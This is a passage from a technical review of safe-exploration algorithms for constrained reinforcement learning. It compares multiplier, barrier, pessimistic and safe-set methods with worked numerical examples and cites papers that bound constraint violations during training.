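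The algorithm in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) needs only four times as many episodes to halve the violation. After each episode, it sets the multiplier to zero if the estimated cost is within the budget, or to a large fixed value if it isn't, instead of building the multiplier up gradually. This value is (L + 1)/ρ, where L is the episode length and ρ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the budget. The designer has to know ρ in advance.

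*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds a safety margin to the damped Lagrangian. The margin tightens the cost limit and shrinks as T^(−1/6), slowly enough to remain larger than the learning errors. Even a fixed margin of 5 helps in the risky-area example, where it lowers the target cost from the limit of 25 to 20. The policies' costs are then 80, 68, 58.4 and so on, and after the first 12 policies none exceeds the limit. The strong violation falls from 275 to about 219. The margin removes the long tail of small violations but barely affects the first few large ones.

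The constant in Zuo and colleagues' bound includes a similar initial phase. The margin may be so large during this phase that no policy can satisfy the tightened limit, so in their proof they assume the worst possible violation for those episodes. The phase can be long, but its length doesn't depend on T, so the bound on total violation stays constant. In their experiments, on small random problems with 20 states, they divided the margin by 100,000 because the theoretical one was too conservative. The algorithm still kept violations near zero, though it earned slightly less reward than its closest rival when the limit was fixed.

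All three algorithms explore by optimism, which is a further reason for caution about relying on these bounds for a curious agent. They add a bonus of roughly 1/√N to an action's estimated reward and lower its estimated cost, so the agent treats an action it has hardly tried as more rewarding and safer than its estimates alone would indicate. A strong bound guarantees that the resulting violations become rare, but it allows all of them to happen at the start. Müller and colleagues consider this unavoidable without further assumptions, because an agent with no information about an action can't tell that the action is unsafe until it tries it.

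### Making the price respond faster

Stooke and colleagues keep the multiplier and change its update. Their rule comes from the PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess cost, I is the running sum of past excesses (never less than zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last policy, or zero if cost fell. The designer chooses the weights K. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the ordinary multiplier update. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as cost returns to the limit. The derivative term can raise the multiplier when cost is rising but still below the limit.

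In simulated robot tasks, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations. Raising the integral gain K_I alone also removed them, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In one task, the derivative term kept cost from overshooting the limit, while both versions without it overshot.

The proportional term does less to reduce the initial lag. If the agent in the risky area uses K_P = K_I = 0.00002, the second policy's excess drops from 44 to 33, but the next two policies' excesses are 30.8 and 25.1, and the total is again 275. Once cost reaches the limit, Δ and the proportional term are both zero, so the running sum has to supply the whole multiplier of 0.0055. The reductions that Stooke and colleagues measured, which count only positive violations, must come from somewhere else, most plausibly from the oscillations.

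In simulations by Müller and colleagues, a higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller, which seems to conflict with the findings of Stooke and colleagues. The results probably differ because Müller and colleagues' algorithm uses one step size for both the policy and the multiplier, while Stooke and colleagues sped up only the multiplier.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the required multiplier 10 times as large, so one tuned for the original scale adapts too slowly. Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the cost term at every update so that, at λ = 1, reward and cost influence the policy equally. Training then looked almost the same when they made rewards 10 times larger or smaller. An exploration bonus that starts large and fades also changes the reward scale during a single run, though their experiments didn't include one.

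An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term. The agent subtracts

λΔ + (μ/2)Δ²

from its objective, and λ then grows by μΔ. The price of one more unit of cost is λ + μΔ, so it rises with the excess immediately, before the multiplier changes. The squared penalty of Wolf and colleagues has this property too, but it always leaves a small excess, which the multiplier removes over time. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, use an augmented Lagrangian with a μ that keeps growing during training and a cost threshold of only 0.1.

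In the risky area, an augmented Lagrangian with μ = 0.001 gives a first excess of 5 and a total of 5.5, without overshoot. The ordinary multiplier can't use a step that large. But the calculation assumes that the agent knows the area's cost before its first visit. A learning agent has to estimate Δ from experience, which it lacks before its first visits, so the early violations would be larger than calculated. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly class augmented Lagrangians among the methods that don't stay feasible while they search. Stooke and colleagues add that the squared term changes the policy update itself and can make it less stable where the cost function curves the wrong way.

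### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no multiplier. Its algorithm, Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization, estimates the current policy's cost before each update. If the cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce cost and ignores reward. When there are several limits, that step reduces the cost for any one limit that the policy exceeds.

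For a curious agent, the advantage is that no bonus can outweigh the cost while the policy is over the limit, so the update is the same at β = 2 as at β = 1. The algorithm also avoids the over-cautious phase, because it returns to pursuing reward as soon as cost is back within the limit. Xu and colleagues criticise multipliers for being slow to do this. In their two simulated tasks, the algorithm's cost followed the limit closely, while a primal-dual method tended to enforce the limits too strictly or too loosely.

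The algorithm still needs time to correct a bad start. If the agent begins at a cost of 80 and each update can lower that by 10, it runs policies with costs of 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 before reaching one within the budget of 25. The excess adds up to 180. Xu and colleagues present the algorithm's ability to start from any policy, feasible or not, as an advantage, and their guarantee allows for such a start. It applies to the policy the algorithm outputs after T updates, which is picked at random from those that appeared to be within the tolerance. That policy's lost reward and excess cost both shrink as 1/√T. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies that were over the limit, even though the agent ran them.

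### Staying inside the limit with a log barrier

A log barrier makes the price depend on how much budget is left. The agent maximises

E[Σ (r + βb)] + w log(d − E[Σ c])

where w is a small positive weight. As cost approaches the budget, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The price of one more unit of cost is w divided by the remaining budget, so it rises before any violation.

With w = 0.03, the agent in the risky area settles at a cost of 20. Doubling the bonus to 1.6 raises the cost to about 22.8. The agent uses more of the remaining budget when the bonus is larger, but no finite bonus makes it worthwhile to use all of it. The drawback of this protection is a permanent gap between the agent's cost and the budget, though the gap shrinks as w does.

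The barrier protects an agent only if it starts within the limit and no policy update takes it past that limit. An update can do so if it is too large or based on a poor estimate of the remaining budget, so Usmanova and colleagues' LB-SGD algorithm adapts the size of each step. *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) applies LB-SGD to constrained MDPs and proves that, with high probability, every policy it runs is feasible, including those used during training. This guarantee is much stronger than a bound on total violation, although it applies to each policy's expected cost, not the cost of every episode.

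According to the survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), the guarantee depends on a safe starting point, the prescribed step sizes and the prescribed amounts of data. Stooke and colleagues note that starting safely can be a problem for a randomly initialised agent. For the curious agent, the designer would have to find, without using the agent's own trial and error, a first policy that keeps it in the risky area less than a quarter of the time.

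The method is also slow. The number of samples it needs to come within ε of the best reward grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a similar method that satisfies the constraints only on average. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs the extra samples because it has to estimate the remaining budget accurately at every step, especially when little is left.

Without those precautions, a log barrier can fail. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Interior-point Policy Optimization, an earlier method that adds a log barrier to a standard deep learning algorithm, on four simulated robot tasks. The method ended above the cost limit in three of them.

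### Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

Yang and colleagues' own method modifies the barrier so that it also works outside the limit. Let g be the cost minus the budget, which is negative for a feasible policy, and let τ be a constant. The penalty is

−(1/τ) log(−g) for g ≤ −1/τ²

and beyond that point it continues as a straight line with slope τ. The price therefore rises as the policy approaches the limit, as with an ordinary log barrier, but stops rising at τ. This means that the method can start from an infeasible policy and recover from a violation. It also means that a sufficiently large exploration bonus can win. If a risky action gains more than τ in bonus per unit of cost, the agent will go over the limit and stay there, just as it would with a fixed penalty.

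The method has an intrinsic reward of its own, which is based on the safety cost. For each action it is proportional to

|A_C(s, a)| / |g|

before some rescaling. A_C(s, a), the cost advantage, is how much more future cost the action leads to than the policy's average action. A gate multiplies the result and is meant to switch the reward on only when the policy's cost is near the limit. The idea is to make the agent explore where its choices matter most for staying within the budget. An action that the agent has never tried earns nothing extra for being new, so this reward can't replace the bonuses that help an agent find a distant goal.

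The formula takes the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that raises future cost by 5 earns the same intrinsic reward as one that lowers it by 5. The barrier still penalises the action that raises cost, while the intrinsic reward encourages it. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, Yang and colleagues wrote that they activate the intrinsic reward only when the policy is moving towards lower cost. That condition would solve the problem, but it doesn't appear in the formula of either version.

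In the four robot tasks, which had speed limits, the method of Yang and colleagues ended training within the cost limit every time and earned the highest reward of the methods that did so. A Lagrangian method ended above the limit in three of the tasks. These results are averages over six runs, and each cost limit was half the cost of an unconstrained agent.

Yang and colleagues also state that their method accumulates less violation than Lagrangian methods, and that the gap grows without limit as training continues. If violations count only when they are positive, this can be true only where the Lagrangian method never stops violating the constraint. In the risky area, the Lagrangian method's total violation stops at 275, so no method could beat it by more than 275. They also give no limit for the new method's own violations. An agent that starts with a strong bonus and an infeasible policy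 will still exceed its budget before the penalty changes its behaviour.

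## Can a curious agent stay within budget from its first episode?

A multiplier rises only after some policy has gone over budget. To prevent the first violation too, an agent has to judge a policy's cost before running it, possibly without data on some of its actions. Several algorithms provably do this for problems with a small number of states and actions. They add an uncertainty term to each action's estimated reward, which makes the agent curious, and another to its estimated cost, which makes the agent cautious. They then choose only among policies whose inflated cost is within the budget.

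### One new action

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the limit is an average of 0.10 per step. A robot has tried an action N times at an average cost of 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true cost lies within

σ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of that average with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, σ is 0.43 after 10 trials and 0.14 after 100. The pessimistic cost estimate, 0.05 + σ, doesn't fall to 0.10 until about 738 trials. An agent that waited for the action to pass this test before trying it would wait forever.

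The way out is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose the robot also has a safe baseline policy that costs 0.02 per step, and it treats an untried action as having the worst possible cost, 1. If it gives a share x of its steps to the new action, its pessimistic cost is x + 0.02(1 − x), which stays within 0.10 as long as x is at most 0.08/0.98, or about 8%. The share can grow as data arrive:

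| Trials so far | Pessimistic cost of the new action | Largest share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 82% |
| 738 | 0.10 | 100% |

If the observed average cost stays at 0.05, the robot completes its 738 trials in about 1,200 steps. With a baseline that has an average cost of 0.09, it could explore on only 1% of its steps at first and would need about 4,300 steps, because the baseline would leave less of the budget for exploration.

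### Assuming the best about cost

The earliest algorithms of this family, in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020), instead subtract the uncertainty from the estimated cost, as do the later multiplier methods with strong bounds. With high probability, the best feasible policy always passes the test, so the algorithm has a policy to run in its first episode and needs no baseline.

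Optimism about cost also lets harmful actions pass, and the total excess cost is highest for actions that are only slightly too harmful. The robot can take an action with a true cost of 0.15 at every step until 0.15 − σ exceeds 0.10, which again takes about 738 trials and adds up to an excess of about 37. An action that costs 1 every time is detected after three trials, for a total excess of 2.7.

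Efroni and colleagues prove that the total violation grows no faster than √K over K episodes. For their two algorithms based on linear programming, this bounds strong violation, but for their two multiplier methods safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. Neither kind of bound guarantees that any particular episode is safe. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), which gives cumulative bounds for larger problems, states that they do not imply safety in each episode.

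### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, replaced optimism about cost with pessimism. Their algorithm OptPess-LP needs a baseline policy whose expected cost per episode, c₀, is known and lies below the budget d. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Before each episode, the algorithm goes through these steps:

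1. Count how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and average the rewards, costs and next states it observed.
2. Compute the uncertainty σ = √(Z/N) for each state and action, where Z grows slowly with the size of the problem and the number of episodes.
3. Raise the estimated reward by βσ, with β = (1 + SH)(1 + 4H/(d − c₀)).
4. Raise the estimated cost by (1 + SH)σ.
5. Work out the baseline's cost under these raised estimates. If it is at least (d + c₀)/2, halfway between the baseline's true cost and the budget, run the baseline.
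6. Otherwise, take all policies whose raised cost is at most d, find the one with the highest raised reward by linear programming, and run it.

The factor SH is there because the agent is also unsure where its actions lead, and a wrong prediction of the next state can affect the cost of every later step. The halfway mark in step 5 guarantees that policies other than the baseline also fit within the budget.

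Step 3 uses the familiar r + βb, with σ as the bonus. The weight on curiosity is much larger than the weight on caution: 11 times as large with six steps per episode and a gap of 2.4 between the baseline's cost and the budget. In the proof, this is because the best policy's estimated cost may exceed the budget early on, so the agent can run only a mixture of that policy and the baseline. The mixture earns less reward, and the bonus has to make up the difference. A smaller gap therefore requires a larger bonus. As before, β does not affect the safety limit.

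Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs is within the budget. In the first episode, however, all counts are zero and even the baseline's pessimistic cost estimate exceeds the budget. The agent therefore stays safe early in training by running the baseline and postponing exploration. The data from this phase cover only what the baseline does, and they mainly serve to lower that estimate.

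That can take a very long time. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Their simplest test has three states in a circle, two actions (move on or stay), six steps per episode, a cost of 1 for staying and a budget of 3. Suppose the baseline costs 0.6, the run lasts a million episodes and δ is 0.05. Even if every episode added a visit to each state and action that the baseline uses, the agent would stay on the baseline for about 219,000 episodes under the formulas above.

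### DOPE's second dose of optimism

Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration (DOPE), an algorithm by Bura and colleagues, keeps the reward bonus and the pessimistic cost, and adds optimism about transition probabilities. It plans with the most favourable probabilities that are consistent with the data. This could lead it to underestimate the cost of a dangerous policy, but the uncertainty term in the cost is large enough to cover the error, and the proof of safety depends on that.

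DOPE starts by running its baseline for a fixed number of episodes, proportional to S²AH⁴/(d − c₀)² up to logarithmic factors. Its error bars on transitions also account for variance, so they shrink much faster where the next state is predictable. In the circle, where every move is deterministic, the same calculation gives about 7,300 episodes for DOPE, compared with 219,000 for OptPess-LP.

The experiments covered the circle, a media player that had to limit its use of a fast connection, and a shop that had to limit its weekly stock costs. Each algorithm ran 20 times. OptPess-LP and DOPE never exceeded the budget in any task. Efroni and colleagues' OptCMDP exceeded it in all of them, although it lost less reward than DOPE in the media and shop tasks. DOPE's losses grew steadily while it ran the baseline, then grew more slowly. OptPess-LP's losses had not slowed by the end of the media and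 shop runs because it had not explored enough. Less cautious baselines helped DOPE slightly. These problems are tiny, with at most 21 states, and their costs represent resource use more than physical harm.

Liu and colleagues offer a multiplier method, OptPess-PrimalDual, for cases where nobody knows a safe policy. The method uses optimistic estimates of cost but adds a safety margin that shrinks over time. The designer must still know the cost of some safe policy. The total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total, and the violations occur in the early episodes.

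The table gives the part of each bound that grows with the number of episodes K, without constants and logarithms. The first row uses Liu and colleagues' restatement of the bound.

| Algorithm | Regret | Total violation | Known safe baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²√(S³AK) | H²√(S³AK) | No |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀) | Constant | No |
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀) | 0 | Yes |
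| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/(d − c₀) | 0 | Yes |

### Finding a better baseline first

The gap d − c₀ appears in every bound except the first. With a budget of 25, switching from a baseline with cost 20 to one with cost 24 shrinks the gap from 5 to 1. This makes DOPE's regret bound five times as large and its baseline phase 25 times as long.

An agent may be able to replace a poor baseline with a better one. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) distinguishes the gap of the designer's baseline from ρ, the largest gap that any policy can achieve. Its algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for safety instead of reward. It uses optimistic cost estimates to find policies that might have a large gap, tries them sparingly, and evaluates them pessimistically. After a number of episodes proportional to 1/((d − c₀)ρ), up to logarithmic factors, it has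 a policy with a gap of at least ρ/2, which becomes the new baseline.

The regret is then of order √K/ρ + 1/((d − c₀)ρ), so a poor baseline causes a one-off loss and no longer slows all later learning. If the supplied baseline has a cost of 24 and the safest policy has a cost of zero, the √K term of the bound falls by a factor of about 25. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on this dependence, except by logarithmic factors.

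The small doses come from a weighted coin toss at the start of each episode. If the new policy's pessimistic cost is w, above the budget, the agent runs the baseline with probability

(w − d)/(w − c₀)

and the new policy otherwise. The rule doesn't contain the reward, so an exploration bonus of any size leaves the guarantee intact. But the agent follows the chosen policy for the whole episode, and the new policy may be far over budget when it runs. "Safe in every episode" here means that the expected cost, including the coin toss, is within the budget.

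### Safe exploration without a reward

An agent that explores before it has a task can use the same approach. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, propose a framework called SWEET. For each policy π it computes U(π), an upper bound on how wrong the agent's model could be about any cost or reward total under that policy. Leaving aside a small allowance for random actions in one version, the agent then solves

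maximise U(π) subject to estimated cost + U(π) ≤ d

The uncertainty that the agent seeks also counts against its budget. If a policy's estimated cost is 0.15 and the budget is 0.25, the agent can choose that policy only if the policy's uncertainty is at most 0.10. As in OptPess-LP, the agent runs a baseline policy until its model of that baseline is accurate enough. Exploration ends when no permitted policy has much uncertainty left.

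The agent must also learn about policies it isn't allowed to run, because a later task could have a different safety limit. It can do this by safely running a mixture of the baseline and a little of an unsafe policy. If the agent were still very uncertain about the unsafe policy, it would be noticeably uncertain about the mixture too. So once it understands all the safe mixtures well, it can't be very uncertain about the unsafe policy. The proof uses this to bound U for every policy.

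Without safety constraints, the best known method of this kind needs about HS²A/ε² episodes to find policies within ε of the best for any later reward. With safe exploration, SWEET needs at most about

(HS²A/ρ²)(1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where κ is the baseline's gap and episode costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The title's "nearly no additional" samples refers to how the number grows with ε and the size of the problem. It treats ρ as a constant, and that constant can be large. With a budget of 0.25 and a safest policy that costs nothing, 1/ρ² is 16. If the later task has its own safety limit with the same margin, the bound grows by another factor of 16. The baseline matters much less. At ε = 0.01, a gap of κ = 0.2 adds only 25 to the 10,000 in the second bracket.

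Huang and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the cost function from the start. A robot in their setting would know that falling down the stairs is harmful, but would have to learn which movements cause a fall.

### Several objectives

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) remove that assumption and extend safe exploration to tasks with conflicting goals, such as speed and low energy use. They keep safety as a constraint rather than trading it off against these goals.

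The PF-CSTRL algorithm explores once, before anyone has said how much each goal matters. Its reward during exploration is the larger of two uncertainties, one about the task rewards and one about where actions lead. It learns the costs as it explores and uses a weighted coin toss to stay within the limits. Afterwards, it can compute a safe policy for any set of preferences without new data. To score a policy, it compares the policy's value for each goal with the best value a safe policy could reach for that goal, and gives the largest weighted shortfalls the most influence.

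With high probability, every policy the agent runs is safe in expectation. After K exploration episodes, its distance from the best policy is an exploration error that shrinks as 1/√K, plus a term for the computation afterwards. A limit on the total cost of an episode multiplies the exploration error by (H/(d − c₀))². For a 100-step episode (H = 100) with a gap d − c₀ of 20, this factor is 25. Offsetting it could take 625 times as many episodes, because the error falls only with the square root of K.

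In the first episode, the coin toss chooses between the baseline and a policy that picks every action at random. With 100 steps, a budget of 25 and a baseline cost of 5, the algorithm runs the random policy with probability 21%. Even if every random action had a cost of 1, the expected cost would be 0.79 × 5 + 0.21 × 100 ≈ 25, which is within the budget. But in about one first episode out of five, the robot would act at random with nothing to stop it.

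### Being able to get home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) combined an exploration bonus with a safety constraint well before these algorithms appeared. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, they noted that most exploration methods assume an agent can recover from any mistake, but a helicopter cannot recover from a crash. Their agent maximises task reward plus an exploration bonus, but considers only policies that would let it return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, whenever someone recalls it. This constraint needs no cost signal. It guards against irreversible harm, but still allows damage that leaves the agent able to return.

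Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter one that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about the transitions. The agent first finds the best way home from every state, then finds the best exploration policy that keeps a sufficient chance of getting home. In tests that included a simulated Martian landscape, the agent explored better than standard methods, which tended to get stuck.

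They also show that planning with the average of all plausible worlds is not enough. Suppose a door has a 50% chance of being permanently jammed. In the average world it opens on half of all attempts, so a robot behind it would always get out by trying again, but in reality half of such robots would never get out. They also stress that an agent has to learn about some actions before trying them, using what it knows about similar places. The counting methods above can't do this because they start from zero for each state and action.

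### What the guarantees rest on

The baseline has to be as safe as the designer believes. In the example with one new action, if the baseline really costs 0.08 per step instead of 0.02, and the robot still takes the new action on 8% of its steps, its average cost is about 0.155 when that action turns out to cost 1. This is more than 50% over the limit. When the baseline's cost is unknown, Li and colleagues run the baseline until its measured cost is clearly below the limit. For a gap of 20 between cost and limit in 100-step episodes, a planned run of 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, their rule requires about 1,500 episodes before any exploration. If no safe policy is known, they accept a constant amount of total violation while the agent finds one.

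The agent also has to observe the costs. Pessimism protects against a lack of data, but it fades as data arrive, even if they don't record the harm. If a manoeuvre damages the robot but the cost signal stays at zero, the manoeuvre's pessimistic cost falls below 0.10 after about 185 trials. The agent would approve it after a quarter as many trials as an action with a correctly recorded cost of 0.05.

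How much the robot can explore also depends on the maximum cost of a step. An untried action counts as cost 1 only because 1 is that maximum. If the worst accident should count as 100, the robot can use the new action in just 0.08% of its steps at first. If the designer leaves the maximum at 1, the robot explores faster, but the guarantee then covers a cost that understates the worst accidents.

The error bars must hold for all actions at once. The figure of 738 trials comes from a bound on one action at one moment. Across 100 actions, up to five such bounds could be wrong on average. Making all 100 hold together with 95% probability raises the number of trials to about 1,660, and repeated checks during training raise it further. The proofs include these corrections, which is one reason the algorithms are so slow. The proofs also assume that each action's average cost stays the same, so old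 data can mislead an agent after a dry floor becomes wet. Robots with continuous states need a learned model, rather than counts, to supply σ.

Mixing a risky action with a safe one works for limits on averages but not for per-step limits. For per-step limits, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* assumes only that some safe policy exists. The agent doesn't know this policy and may violate the limits while exploring, but the paper bounds the total violation.

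Sometimes the budget itself is uncertain, as when a self-driving car enters a region with unfamiliar traffic rules. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025), the agent estimates its safety thresholds from experience, giving more weight to recent episodes. The algorithm, SPOT, can use either the strictest or the most lenient plausible thresholds. Both versions have bounds on regret and total violation that grow as √K, and safe episodes may again cancel unsafe ones in that total. The strict version can reduce violations by giving up some reward, but it has no guarantee for the first episode, when the agent has not yet observed any thresholds.

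## Can one uncertainty estimate drive both curiosity and caution?

A robot with continuous positions and speeds can't rely on counts, so its epistemic uncertainty σ has to come from a learned model that predicts the result of each action with an error bar. Several algorithms use this σ both as an exploration bonus and as a safety margin on cost.

For a single untried action, the two uses conflict, because a high σ raises both the curiosity reward and the pessimistic cost. Over many episodes they can help each other if the agent explores only inside its safe set. Data from inside the set shrink σ, which lowers the pessimistic cost of similar policies, so more of them pass the safety test.

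### How a safe set grows

The idea comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, a way of tuning a machine's settings through trials that must all be safe. Sui and colleagues published its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and an error bar for every untried setting. The error bar widens with distance from the settings already tried.

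Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting of a drone's controller, and a flight is safe if a measured safety margin is at least zero. At the current setting, the estimated margin is 3 ± 2, so it could be as low as 1. If the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of the setting, every setting within 1 unit must be safe. More flights at the same setting might narrow the estimate to 3 ± 0.5, in which case every setting within 2.5 units must be safe. The drone is no safer than before, but the engineer can now show that more settings are safe. Even knowing that the margin here is exactly 3 would only show that settings within 3 units are safe, so going further requires flights near the edge of this larger range.

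SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of safe settings, those that might be the best and those whose trial might certify new settings as safe. It always tries the most uncertain setting across both groups. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that this rule enlarges the safe set after a finite number of trials whenever enlargement is possible. While the safe set stays the same, neither group can gain members, and each trial reduces the limited amount left to learn about them. According to *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), the most uncertain safe settings usually lie on the edge of the safe set, so the rule tends to expand the set efficiently.

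A search that pursues only reward can miss the best safe setting. As *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, such a search tests the edge of the safe set only while the best setting could plausibly lie near it. Once settings well inside the set look better, the search stops testing the edge and the set stops growing, even if a better safe setting lies beyond it. Pure expansion wastes tests, because it keeps testing the edge long after the set has stopped growing. One compromise is StageOpt, which *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes as an expansion stage followed by a separate optimisation stage.

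*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies safe-set expansion to an agent that moves through an environment. A robot has to travel to a certified state, whereas an engineer can switch a drone to any certified setting. The algorithm therefore accepts only states that the agent can reach safely and return from, much as Moldovan and Abbeel required.

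### ActSafe

Methods that store and expand an explicit safe set work only for policies with a few parameters. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) extends the approach to policies with hundreds of thousands of parameters. Its agent knows the reward and cost functions but has to learn how the world responds to its actions. For each state s and action a, its model predicts the next state, μ(s, a), with uncertainty σ(s, a). Any model of the world whose predictions stay within zσ of μ for every state and action counts as plausible, where z sets the width of the error bars.

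The algorithm, ActSafe, has two phases. In the expansion phase, which lasts a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores its task. The bonus for each step is

b = ‖σ(s, a)‖

and the agent runs the policy in the safe set with the highest expected total bonus. In the second phase, it drops the bonus and maximises task reward within the safe set. In both phases, the agent judges a policy by its worst expected cost in any plausible world f:

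P(π) = max_f E_f[Σ c]

The safe set starts with policies that the designer knows to be within the budget. The agent adds a new policy π if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D limits how much extra cost π could incur, given how far its actions differ from those of π′. This is the drone example with policies in place of settings. Suppose the budget is 25 and a known policy has a true cost of 15. If its worst-case cost is 22 at first, the agent can add only policies that differ from it by at most 3 units of cost. Once data have lowered the worst case to 16, the allowance is 9.

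As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs is within the budget in expectation, including the first. They also prove that a long enough expansion phase leads to a policy within ε of the best one that H rounds of expansion could certify. The required number of episodes can be very large and depends on the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length makes it at least 64 times as large. The theorem also doesn't cover safe policies that can't be reached from the starting ones through a chain of small, certifiable changes.

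The proof assumes that the designer has at least one safe policy, that random disturbances are Gaussian, and that costs and dynamics change at a limited rate. It also assumes that the dynamics belong to a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with norm at most B. The norm measures how complicated a function is, so this bound rules out dynamics that vary too sharply. Given B, a Gaussian process can supply well-calibrated error bars, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ they contain the true dynamics everywhere and in every episode.

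### Testing ActSafe

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole on a cart. The pendulum incurred a cost when it turned too fast, with a budget of zero, and the cart incurred one when it moved too far from the centre, with a budget of 0.75. Each agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright.

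The two baselines were OPAX, which seeks out model uncertainty without a safety constraint, and ActSafe without pessimism, which calculated cost from μ alone. ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration, while both baselines were unsafe. The version without pessimism still had a budget, but the bonus sent the agent where μ was least reliable, so its cost estimates were worst for the policies that the bonus favoured. ActSafe's caution left it with less reward than either baseline.

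Even this test relaxed the theorem's requirements. The agent treated the highest-cost trajectory among several sampled from its model as the worst case, and it used a large fixed penalty instead of a hard limit.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The networks' disagreement about the next state serves as σ, as in the disagreement bonus of Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta. Instead of searching for the worst plausible world, the agent adds a margin to the cost of each step:

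c + mσ

With a large enough weight m, this gives an upper bound on the true cost. But As and colleagues chose m by tuning, which doesn't guarantee that it is large enough.

These agents also began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, during which nothing enforced the safety limit. As and colleagues argue that a network with random initial weights can't ensure safety without further prior knowledge. They compare the warm-up to collecting data under supervision, and note that it makes up less than 5% of training. But during those episodes, the model and its uncertainty estimates have had the least data to correct them. The theorem covers the first episode, but the neural-network experiments require safety only from episode 201.

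A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another experiment, the agent spent 300,000 steps in one simulated environment before moving to a second with different motor and floor properties. Versions without pessimism or without the log-barrier optimiser did not always stay safe after the move.

After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than three other methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with a safety-cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. It earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA, which had much higher safety costs. In three harder tasks without the reward hints that normally guide the robot towards its goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued only task reward, and it exceeded the limit just once.

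An earlier algorithm helps separate the effects of caution and curiosity. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) combined worst-case costs with a log barrier but used no exploration bonus. On Safety Gym tasks with the usual reward hints, its algorithm was the only one of the three methods tested that stayed within the limit throughout training. The other two took about 1.5 million steps to come within it. Pessimism without curiosity was therefore enough for safety in those tasks, and the bonus seems to matter mainly when reward is hard to find.

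A constraint can also make exploration faster. In a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough about the dynamics in 1 million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, this is because ActSafe explores a smaller region. OPAX spent some of its time learning about unsafe states, which a safe policy would never visit.

### Doing the task while exploring

ActSafe's theorem covers reward only after the expansion phase. If the best policy earns 100 units of reward per episode and expansion takes 1,000 episodes, the agent could forgo 100,000 units without contradicting the theorem. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, pursues the task from the start.

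SOOPER needs a safe baseline policy, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. During each real episode, the agent keeps a running total of the cost. Before it acts, it adds to this total a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the baseline. If the sum is below the budget d, it takes the action, and otherwise the baseline takes over.

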